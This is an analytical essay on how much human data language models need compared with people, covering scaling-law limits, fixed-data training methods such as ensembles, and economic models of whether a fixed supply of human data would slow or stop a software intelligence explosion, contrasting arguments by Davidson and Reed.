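- In learning from scratch, the network starts with random parameters, so all of its training data counts.
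- In learning a new skill after pretraining, only the additional examples count.
- In learning from examples in the prompt, the parameters don't change at all, and the model loses the skill when the conversation ends.

A model that needs a great deal of data to learn from scratch can then learn very quickly from a prompt, because the earlier data makes the later learning fast.

### People compared with models

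In June 2026, Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models learn far less efficiently than people. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. He says frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a million times as much. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 135,000 times a person's total once words are converted to tokens.

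The ratio overstates the gap for any one skill, since a model learns dozens of languages and more law, medicine and programming than any person does. But Patel also sees a large gap in learning after pretraining. He writes that teaching a model each professional skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples, grading rules and explanations, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. A model may also make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task that a student would try once or twice, but those attempts use computing power, not human data.

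Patel's other example is driving, which a teenager learns in about 20 hours. He says that even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday physical experience, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. However, the companies are aiming for a higher standard than a new driver's, and they need enormous mileage to find rare situations. Their models also have to be small enough to run on the car's computer, and small models need more data than large ones to perform equally well. A fairer test would be to train a large general-purpose model on years of ordinary video and then give it 20 hours of driving.

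One objection to these comparisons is that evolution had already trained the brain before birth. Patel replies that the genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the terabytes of parameters in a frontier model. At two bits for each of its 3 billion letters, the genome actually holds only about 0.75 gigabytes, which strengthens his point. He thinks evolution found something more like good settings and goals for learning. This convincingly answers the idea that babies are born with the equivalent of a pretrained model. But a good learning rule can save a great deal of data even if it is short, so evolution may explain much of the gap without having stored much knowledge.

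Another objection is that people also learn from their senses. Patel estimates that counting sensory experience would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the gap with Qwen3 to a factor of hundreds or a few thousand. He answers that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Blindness is the stronger example, because sight probably supplies most of the sensory data. He also claims that deaf people who sign and read take in far less language than hearing people, but this is doubtful for children who grow up among fluent signers. Nobody has a good way to convert an hour of sight into tokens, so the size of the remaining gap is very uncertain.

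A reader on Dwarkesh Patel's website objected that people are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so it is unfair to compare how much data each needs to reach the same loss. The reader suggested comparing how well each learns a language from material in front of them, and thought models would win. They may well, but that would test learning from the prompt, not whether a model could have acquired its general ability from less text. A model also doesn't retain the language once the prompt is gone, whereas a person still knows it the next day.

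### How far larger models can replace data

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, while Patel guesses that frontier models have around 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse roughly corresponds to a parameter, the brain's larger size might explain its data efficiency. The Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, estimates how much data a larger model could save.

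Start with a model whose N parameters and D tokens give the lowest possible loss for its training compute. At this point, moving a little of the budget from text to parameters lowers one penalty exactly as much as it raises the other. That requires

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The penalty for finite size is therefore b/a times the penalty for finite text, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its text penalty can rise to that whole amount without increasing the loss. If D′ is the amount of text it needs, then

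B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the maximum saving in text is a factor of 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024, it is 2.05^2.73, or about 7. Patel rounds the saving to ten. A and B cancel out, so the limit is the same for compute-optimal models of any size. Most of the saving comes from the first increases in model size. On the revised constants, a model 20 times larger, which would match the brain on Patel's figures, needs about a quarter of the text.

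However, most current models train on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, so making them larger could replace more of that text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters. Under the revised constants, a compute-optimal model could match its loss with about 3 trillion tokens, and an infinitely large model could do so with about 0.43 trillion, a 77-fold reduction. These figures are only a rough illustration, because the formula describes networks that use all their parameters on every token, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro does not.

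The whole derivation assumes that the formula holds far outside its fitted range. The original experiments used models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens, and the formula already fitted poorly for the runs with the fewest tokens per parameter. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found errors of several percent where model size and text were most out of balance. They reduced these errors by adding one exponent, k, so that the benefits of size and text depend on each other:

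L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

Two models still have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, so the limit is again (1 + b/a)^(1/b), though the fitted exponents are different. The limit would be 4 if both exponents were 0.5 and 32 if both were 0.2. To reach 100,000, both would have to be about 0.06. Size alone is therefore very unlikely to explain Patel's gap, even if the figure of 7 or 8.5 is badly wrong.

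Loss may not be the right measure, though. Another reader on Dwarkesh pointed out that a small fall in loss could take a model past a threshold beyond which it learns new tasks much faster. The formula can't rule this out, because it doesn't describe how quickly a trained model learns new tasks.

### Training on a fixed amount of text

A better training method can reduce the amount of data needed even when a larger model can't. Researchers measure the saving much as they measure a compute-efficiency gain, by dividing the amount of text a reference method would need to reach the same loss by the amount the new method used. This ratio depends heavily on how good the reference method is.

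In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained models on 200 million tokens and found that the usual recipe soon stopped benefiting from more compute. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best result under the usual recipe.

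They got below that floor with ensembles, which average the predictions of models trained from different random starting points. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The 5.17-fold data saving reported for the full method assumes infinitely many infinitely large models, but the best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, gave a 3.75-fold saving. Running several models takes more compute than running one, but a single small model trained on an eight-model ensemble's output kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

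The first version of the paper also reported a 17.5-fold reduction in the mathematics text needed. Eight copies of a Llama model, each trained further on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained on 73 billion. But the copy trained on 73 billion tokens used the original training settings, and better settings might have improved its score too. Smaller batches alone had raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The abstract of the version published in 2026 omits the 17.5-fold figure.

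The NanoGPT Slowrun turns the same problem into a public contest. Entrants get a fixed 100 million tokens of web text and essentially unlimited compute, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report a 12.9-fold saving in data over the contest's reference recipe. They save a copy of the model every two passes through the text, train each new copy partly to imitate the previous one, and combine the copies' predictions with weights fitted on separate text. An ordinary ensemble of eight models had already reached about 10-fold, so most of the saving came from known methods. The 12.9-fold figure doesn't show that this method is better than the one with a 5.17-fold saving, because the reference recipes differ.

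The Slowrun also allows a rough comparison with people. Patel estimates that a child has encountered 100 million tokens' worth of words by about the age of seven. After 960 passes in total, the best *q0* ensemble answered only 49% of the questions correctly in ARC-Easy, a test of simple school science. A seven-year-old might not do well on a written science test either, but the model, which had no other experience to learn from, still falls far short of a child's general understanding.

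Other methods add smaller gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that hiding random parts of the input during some of the training helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) finds that rephrasing the text lowers the loss further even when combined with ensembles, though the model that rephrases it can add information from the human data it was trained on.

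### The cost in compute and time

These savings require a lot of compute. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier training recipes can make a model worse as the compute budget grows. On 100 million tokens, the predicted best loss stopped improving at about 10^19 operations and then rose. Adjusting weight decay and the learning rate to each model's size and number of passes over the data, and adding ensembles, kept the loss falling up to 10^20 operations.

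They also estimate when it becomes worthwhile to train a second model instead of a larger one:

compute = 14,000 × U^1.9

U is the number of unique tokens. For 100 million tokens, the threshold is about 2 × 10^19 operations. For 10 trillion, it is about 7 × 10^28, hundreds of times the 10^26 that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. The rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, so the larger figure is a very long extrapolation. Even so, it suggests that getting most of these savings is still too expensive for a developer with trillions of tokens.

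Time may be an even tighter limit. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, finds that repeated text works best with small batches, where the model reads fewer passages before each adjustment to its parameters. Using small batches, reshuffling documents into new sequences on each pass, and regularising the part of the network that represents tokens together raised the useful number of passes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 8 to 32. But smaller batches require more adjustments, which have to be made one after another. Min's illustrative projection for a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens is 214 passes, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100 chips.

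The total is about 9 × 10^26 operations, which is not far beyond current compute budgets. In Min's simulation, splitting the model across eight times as many chips would make training only 3.75 times faster, so it would still take about six years. Training with larger batches would be faster but give a worse result. Min stresses that the projection goes far beyond the models tested, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on at most 3 billion tokens.

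### Better learners or more relevant data

Patel doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and thinks developers have mainly given them broader and better data. The fixed-data experiments show that more efficient training is possible, and contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the text needed to reach one target by more than 90% without changing the corpus. Neither result shows whether frontier models became more sample-efficient. While new text was easy to get, developers had little reason to use extra compute to need less of it, so frontier models may be less sample-efficient than known methods allow.

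Testing released models can't show whether newer ones are better learners. If an older model needs 500 examples to learn an unfamiliar programming language and a newer one needs 50, the newer model may be a better learner, or it may have been trained on more languages that resemble this one.

A laboratory could separate these explanations by extending the test Millidge proposed to four models of the same size, one for each combination of old or new training recipe and old or new data. After pretraining, the laboratory would teach each model a programming language invented after the data was collected, once through further training and once through examples in the prompt. The improvement would come from the learning method if the model trained with the new recipe on old data needed only about 50 examples, and from the data if the model trained with the old recipe on new data needed about 50.

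The new data might make the model better at learning in general, or it might help only because it contains similar languages. The laboratory could find out by inventing several languages, some close to existing ones and others very different. The advantage should shrink as the languages become less familiar if it came only from similar examples. If it persisted even for the strangest languages, the model would have learned a general way of learning and would need fewer human examples for later skills.

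## Models of self-improving AI with a fixed data supply

AI systems may themselves discover training methods that need fewer human examples. They already write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Economists have begun to model what would happen if AI also took over the research. They worry most about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

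### The feedback loop

Research makes algorithms more efficient, efficient algorithms produce more capable AI from the same compute, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's models could do the work of 20 million human researchers, though the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. The estimate also assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models.

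Working against this, good ideas become harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that most of these models borrow from growth economics:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the software and Ȧ is the rate at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The larger β is, the more quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, L grows in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates if the return to research, r = λ/β, is greater than 1.

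Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, though the 90% intervals for two of them extend well below 1. Using averages of those estimates, they calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before, and that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data.

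### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that AI does all the research. In their model, research effort R combines human researchers, AI researchers and the compute used for experiments. A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, and C is capability. With no outside growth in inputs, progress accelerates when

[ε(Ȧ,R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

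Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%:

- ε(Ȧ,R) is the effect of research effort on the rate at which efficiency improves.
- ε(Ȧ,A) is the effect of past progress on that rate. It is below 1 if each further percentage gain is harder to find.
- ε(R,C) is the effect of capability on research effort.
- ε(C,A) is the effect of efficiency on capability.

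The term in square brackets is again the return to research, and the whole product measures the strength of the loop. If the product is below 1, each round of improvement brings a smaller proportional gain than the last, and progress slows without more people or chips.

The estimated return is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On this scale, ε(C,A) is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The remaining elasticity, ε(R,C), must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means that one more point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research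 at least 15% more productive.

The current figure is probably lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 16 points below Opus 4.8, and studies from that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speedup. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also expect the benefit per point to be rising, which an average doesn't show.

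The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. Using the tenfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho considers most likely, instead of the threefold gain, would raise the return to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI says that the share of its research compute used for AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. The calibration is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for determining whether acceleration has begun.

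### Where data enters

The equation above has no term for data, but a fuller version of the model makes capability depend on efficiency, training compute and data. A fixed supply of data can then reduce ε(C,A), because better algorithms have less new material to work with.

A fixed data supply can stop acceleration only if the shortage gets worse as algorithms improve, making each successive gain in efficiency less useful. Suppose the shortage instead made every model 30% less capable. Research would be slower throughout, but a 1% gain in efficiency would still raise capability by the same percentage as it would with unlimited data, so the condition for acceleration would not change.

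Cunningham and colleagues see little sign of this so far, since capability has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. But developers also greatly enlarged their datasets over that range, so the trend doesn't show what would happen if data stopped growing.

A data shortage could also affect some abilities and not others. The model separates the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. If data is plentiful for coding but scarce for running factories, algorithms could improve ever faster while AI's ability to run factories barely improves.

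### A worked example

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study how well compute can replace researchers with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. The same function can show how well efficiency might replace data:

C = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × D^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

D is the amount of data. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The table shows the resulting capability if A, D and C all start at 1 and efficiency then rises tenfold. The equal weights and the values of σ are illustrative.

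| σ | Data fixed | Each unit of data goes 3.2 times as far | Each unit of data goes ten times as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (strong complements) | 1.2 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 0.8 (weak complements) | 2.7 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 10 |

With fixed data and strong complements, nearly all of the tenfold gain in efficiency is wasted, and capability can never exceed 1.2. With weak complements the ceiling is 16, but the loop weakens long before capability reaches it. At the start, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%. After the tenfold gain, it raises capability by only 0.36%. If its other parts stayed the same, a loop that started with a strength of 1.2 would fall below 1 after efficiency rose about fourfold with weak complements, or just 9% with strong ones.

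The assumption of weak complements may be closer to reality. The scaling law has the same mathematical form, apart from its fixed minimum loss, and the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from the Chinchilla experiments imply an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.74 between model size and text. This is the closest thing to a measurement of σ, but it applies to predicting ordinary text. Increasing model size may be much less effective at making up for skills that are entirely missing from the data.

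The last two columns show the effect of algorithms that also learn more from each unit of data. If the same improvement raises compute efficiency and data efficiency equally, capability rises tenfold for any σ, and a fixed supply of data doesn't limit the gain. Tom Davidson relies on this possibility in his essay for Forethought. He defines software progress as getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so continued progress doesn't require a growing dataset. Cunningham and colleagues also cite the 2024 finding of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that most algorithmic progress in language models improved data efficiency, though that finding is fragile.

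The middle column may be more realistic than either extreme. If better algorithms make compute go ten times as far but data only 3.2 times as far, capability reaches only 3.8 when compute and data are strong complements. Progress is then nearly as slow as improvement in data efficiency, which researchers have measured much less well than compute efficiency.

### Correcting the return to research

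Human data also affects the model through historical estimates of r. As Epoch AI explains, forecasters infer r from past growth rates. If software quality has grown faster than the research effort behind it, they conclude that r is above 1. But some of that growth may have come from human data that researchers bought or collected, and AI systems doing the research would lose this help if the supply stopped growing.

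Suppose research effort doubles and efficiency rises 2.83-fold. The measured return is 1.5, because 2.83 is 2^1.5. Suppose also that half of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from new human data. New human data and everything else then each raised efficiency 1.68-fold. If human data stops growing, the next doubling of research effort raises efficiency only 1.68-fold. The usable return is then 0.75, and progress slows down instead of accelerating. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the share that came from new human data.

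Acceleration requires the share of measured progress that depended on new human data to be less than 1 − 1/r, where r is the return. For a return of 1.5, the limit is one third. For the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, the limit ranges from 17% at a return of 1.2 to 47% at 1.9. The same correction raises the 15% threshold. If half of the measured progress depended on new human data, the return in that calibration would fall from 1 to 0.5, and one point on the capability index would have to raise research productivity by 31%.

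This correction covers only human data that improves results for the same compute, such as expert-written tasks or text about subjects that the older data lacked. It excludes most of the benefit of more web text, which estimates of software progress already count as growth in compute.

AI researchers can keep curating old text, by filtering and remixing it, after people stop supplying more. Most of the 12-fold gain from newer corpora in Patel and Han's experiment came from such selection. Suppose that two-thirds of the data's contribution in the example above was curation. Then only a sixth of the total gain stops, and the usable return is 1.25, so progress still accelerates. But as the gains from filtering a fixed stock of text run out, the return falls towards 0.75.

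*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a newer calibration, leaves less room for any correction. It separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. An intelligence explosion needs both, because the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress unless capability improves, and a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks if efficiency doesn't improve too.

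Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, but the 95% intervals are wide (0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52), and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. When simulations are ranked by this rate, an explosion occurs in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

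The model doesn't account for limits on training data. If as little as 7% of the measured efficiency gain came from new human data, the efficiency return of 1.07 would fall below 1. The capability return could lose about 70% before falling below 1, but it may also depend more on human data. The capability return is based on the length of the software and research tasks that models can complete, and developers have trained models for such work on large numbers of coding tasks written by people or derived from human-written code.

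### The comparison with fixed compute

The best-known objection to a software intelligence explosion is that a limited supply of chips could prevent it. AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, so if the stock of chips is fixed, a million more researchers may just have to wait for compute. In Whitfill and Wu's constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. If σ is above 1, additional researchers can make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

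One paper estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research, from the spending of four AI laboratories between 2014 and 2024. Measuring compute directly gave an estimate of 2.58, which suggests that laboratories can easily replace compute with labour. Measuring it by the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the size of the largest models gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make compute and labour strong complements. The evidence is thin, because the paper had only 27 observations and assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training. Even so, researchers know more about how well labour substitutes for compute than about how well anything substitutes for data.

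Compute growth distorts historical estimates of r much as data growth does. Some algorithms work better in larger training runs, so part of the measured software progress may have needed more chips. Davidson notes in the Forethought essay that if holding training compute constant would have halved the rate of algorithmic progress, r would also be half as large. He thinks this could well prevent an explosion, but counts it as a limit on compute.

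The two corrections overlap, so a forecaster can't subtract both in full. Suppose 40% of past gains needed growing compute and 40% needed new human data. A measured return of 1.5 falls to 0.9 if these were the same gains, and to 0.3 if they were separate. Some overlap is certain, because training on more tokens takes more compute. According to a note in Forethought's newsletter edition of the essay, a developer with a fixed amount of training compute couldn't keep increasing its data by orders of magnitude anyway. A shortage of ordinary text therefore adds little to the compute objection. A lack of particular skills or high-quality examples is a separate problem, since a small amount of the right material can matter a great deal.

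Data also has an advantage over chips, because a thousand experiments can use the same dataset at once. Both historical corrections may also be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because compute was growing, and that with fixed compute they would look for different ones. Researchers with a fixed supply of data would likewise have more reason to look for methods that need less of it.

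### Data from deployment

Data may not stay fixed if AI is useful enough for people to pay for it. Revenue buys chips and expert work, and customers' use of the product can generate training data. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the core loop described above:

core loop + ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)] + gains from more research compute > 1

Y is output, either a whole economy's or one company's revenue, and T is training compute. The data loop is the product of two elasticities, the effect of capability on output and the effect of data on capability. For illustration, if 1% more capability raised revenue by 0.5% and 1% more data raised capability by 0.2%, the data loop would add 0.1. Adding the core loop of about 0.6 from the calibration would bring the total to about 0.7, so the loops through compute would have to supply the rest.

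Even 0.1 may be too high, because the formula assumes that doubling output doubles the rate at which useful data arrives. A million more conversations about the same spreadsheet errors would count fully in the formula, but a model would learn very little from them.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this loop for a whole economy. Each task produces data as people or machines perform it, and that data makes machines better at the task, so workers help train the machines that replace them. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy has to keep doing tasks with little data, so data accumulates there too and automation eventually spreads to every task. When tasks are easy to substitute, production can concentrate on tasks with plenty of data, and automation may remain partial. Data that is useful for several related tasks can overcome this by spreading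 automation from one to the next.

The speed of automation depends on investment. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time, so the decline eventually becomes very slow. If the share were inversely proportional to the square root of time, for example, each halving would require the elapsed time to quadruple. When the economy can build more machines, the model produces explosive growth, even if additional data brings steeply diminishing returns.

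*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also combines technological and economic feedback. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Growth in a real economy could not become infinite, but the result shows how modest automation outside software can reinforce progress within it. The scenario differs from a software intelligence explosion because the stock of chips grows.

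These loops are slower than the software loop because they involve building, selling and collecting. Ord shows that growth can approach infinity in finite time only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. If every new model needed two months of fresh data from hospitals or factories, no round could take less than two months, however capable the AI researchers were. Progress could still be faster than exponential, but capability could not reach infinity in finite time.

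### The missing measurements

Nobody has measured ε(R,C), the effect of capability on research effort, in a form that fits the acceleration condition. Surveys cover how much AI speeds up individual workers, not how much more research a laboratory gets from a slightly better model. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much laboratories spend on running AI researchers, and very few for how much they spend on data. They also have little evidence on how capability affects economic output.

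The main unknowns about data are how strongly capability responds to new human material, how easily better algorithms can replace that material, and how much past software progress depended on it. A laboratory could estimate how easily algorithms can replace new material by training each year's new recipe on a dataset frozen several years earlier. If the gains from newer recipes on the frozen data shrank relative to their gains on current data, the fixed data supply would be weakening the self-improvement loop.

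Surveying research managers would be cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Managers could also estimate how much progress they would make with twice as much new human data, and with none.

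## Would the end of human data growth halt or slow self-improvement?

Until someone makes those measurements, forecasters have to argue from how AI research works. In a September 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that data limits will slow a software intelligence explosion but won't stop it from accelerating. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that automated AI research won't quickly produce superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything).

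The debate often merges three outcomes. AI could automate AI research. That research could then accelerate, with each improvement arriving sooner than the last. AI could also master work across the wider economy, including jobs that have little to do with computers. Davidson's essay covers all three, while Reed's is mainly about the wider economy. Reed's views on AI research come from comments he made to Transformer.

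| Outcome | Davidson | Reed |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | Missing data could delay this significantly | Hard to master, because much of the skill is unrecorded |
| AI research accelerates | Data limits slow it, probably by less than a factor of two | Data limits draw it out by several years |
| AI masters the wider economy | Mostly within a year of the explosion, in competitive industries | Only through slow, costly work in the real economy |

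### Davidson's argument

Davidson starts from "AI-human parity", the point at which a company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The two together would do far better than either alone, because people could leave execution to AI and concentrate on setting direction. Davidson guesses that the company would then have about ten times as much research labour. If progress depends equally on labour and compute, software would improve roughly three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2).

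When AI systems reach parity with human researchers, they will be faster, more numerous and better read, but Davidson expects that they will still need far more examples than humans do to learn something new. He therefore expects two slowdowns.

Davidson expects improvements in training data to slow at the "human-quality ceiling", the quality of the best data that developers can readily get from human experts or from things people have built. So far, developers have moved their data towards this ceiling by filtering out material far below it and buying material close to it. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Above the ceiling, developers have no more such data to collect, so AI has to use scarce compute to work out better demonstrations than any it has seen, or build RL environments that reward better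 software than any that exists. Davidson thinks this will work, because setting a hard task and checking the answer is easier than solving it.

The other slowdown is the "paradigm tax". Models can work with the Transformer because people have written millions of posts and tutorials about it and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a model that learns inefficiently won't master it from a few AI-written papers. AI could then be worse than humans at working with its own invention until it has generated many varied examples. A company can avoid this problem by passing up a promising technique, but that slows progress too. Davidson expects the tax to disappear once AI has found better ways to learn.

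### Reed's argument

Reed's argument starts from the uneven abilities of current models, which he takes as evidence that models become good at what they practise rather than gaining a general intelligence that carries over to everything else.

Reed argues that AI companies lack the data for models to practise most tasks. For most jobs, the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He guesses that without the internet, reaching today's level of coding ability would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most occupations are in that position now. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because the data to learn from doesn't exist.

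Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap. An AI system that can't measure a skill can't tell whether simulated practice has improved it. He cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench coding solutions that automatic graders accept. And some information, such as what customers will pay for, doesn't exist until someone offers them the product.

Reed says that Claude can write good advice about the card game Dominion but plays it poorly, which shows that reading about a task is different from practising it. But the example is weaker than it looks, because developers can simulate Dominion in software and a model could practise against itself, as AlphaZero did at chess. Reed's argument is much stronger for tasks such as negotiating a contract or running a restaurant, where success depends on how other people respond.

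### Scarce experts

People who build RL environments already report a shortage of expertise. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes environments for several frontier developers, including some environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. McIntyre told Transformer that designing those tasks takes skilled attackers, and that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world". He warned that expanding too quickly would "just produce slop". He sells this work, so he has some interest in describing it as difficult, but the founders and researchers Barber and Denain interviewed also said good tasks were hard to produce.

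Reed cites the environment builder Mechanize, which describes one engineer spending about a week on a single weakness in a model. At a week each, 10,000 environments would take roughly 200 years of engineers' time. Much of this work is programming, which AI can increasingly do. Knowing which attacks matter, or what a competent lawyer would notice in a contract, is harder to automate.

This shortage most directly affects the first outcome, automating AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from but little data that shows research taste, the judgment of which ideas are worth pursuing. Davidson accepts that developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the researchers' work. He thinks that once automation is under way, AI will have an advantage in AI research that it lacks in other fields, because the company can watch it fail at real research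 tasks and make data to fix each weakness.

One reader of Forethought's essay objected that research taste has to keep up with a moving frontier, so an explosion may be impossible before AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Davidson answered a similar objection by saying that people would keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce. Without people, AI would rely on constant testing and long periods of thought, and its strengths elsewhere would have to make up for the delay. This answer is plausible at parity with people, but it gives human judgment a larger role in the early explosion than the phrase "automated research" suggests.

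### Whether the handicap stays equal

Davidson's case for continued acceleration depends on data limits slowing every step by about the same proportion. In his example, AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, then 1 month to reach superintelligence. If data limits make both steps 50% longer, they take 6 months and 1.5 months, and progress still accelerates.

This example leaves a lot of room for error, since the second step would take as long as the first only if its handicap were four times as large. Other forecasts leave less room. Chan and colleagues calculated that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. Acceleration would then stop if the handicap grew by 32% with each doubling (1/0.76 is 1.32). To keep it stopped, the handicap would have to continue growing at that rate, reaching about 16 times its original size after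 ten doublings. If a 50% handicap appeared suddenly at the human-quality ceiling, one doubling would take 14% longer than the one before, but later doublings would get shorter again.

A more serious problem with assuming an equal handicap is that developers obtained more human data every year, including the years from which forecasters estimate the return to research. The assumption makes sense if human data was a fixed stock that made every step easier by the same proportion. But a growing supply may have offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. If so, ending the growth in data would make the handicap larger with each step.

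For example, with a measured return to research of 1.5, acceleration ends if a third of past gains came from growth in human data. Each doubling of efficiency then takes a twofold rise in research effort instead of a 1.59-fold one, so the effort needed, relative to what it would have been if human data had kept growing, rises by 26% per doubling. The same shortage can therefore permanently slow each step if human data was constant, or end acceleration if it was growing.

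Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that finding that most software progress came from better data could lower their estimate of the chance of such an explosion. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter adds that laboratories will have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom environments by the time AI automates research, so the easiest gains from data may be gone by then. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that each further task is becoming more expensive to solve.

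Davidson has two replies. First, data in many fields is already close to the human-quality ceiling, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling probably matters little. Second, if data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, past progress was already slowed by that growing difficulty. Progress beyond the ceiling could then accelerate more than forecasts suggest, because the difficulty would stop growing. He considers this second possibility less likely, since collecting existing data and constructing new data seem quite different.

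Assuming an equal handicap is therefore reasonable only if AI can expand its own supply of good data about as fast as developers expanded the supply of human data. The best evidence that it can comes from mathematics.

### Mathematics beyond human data

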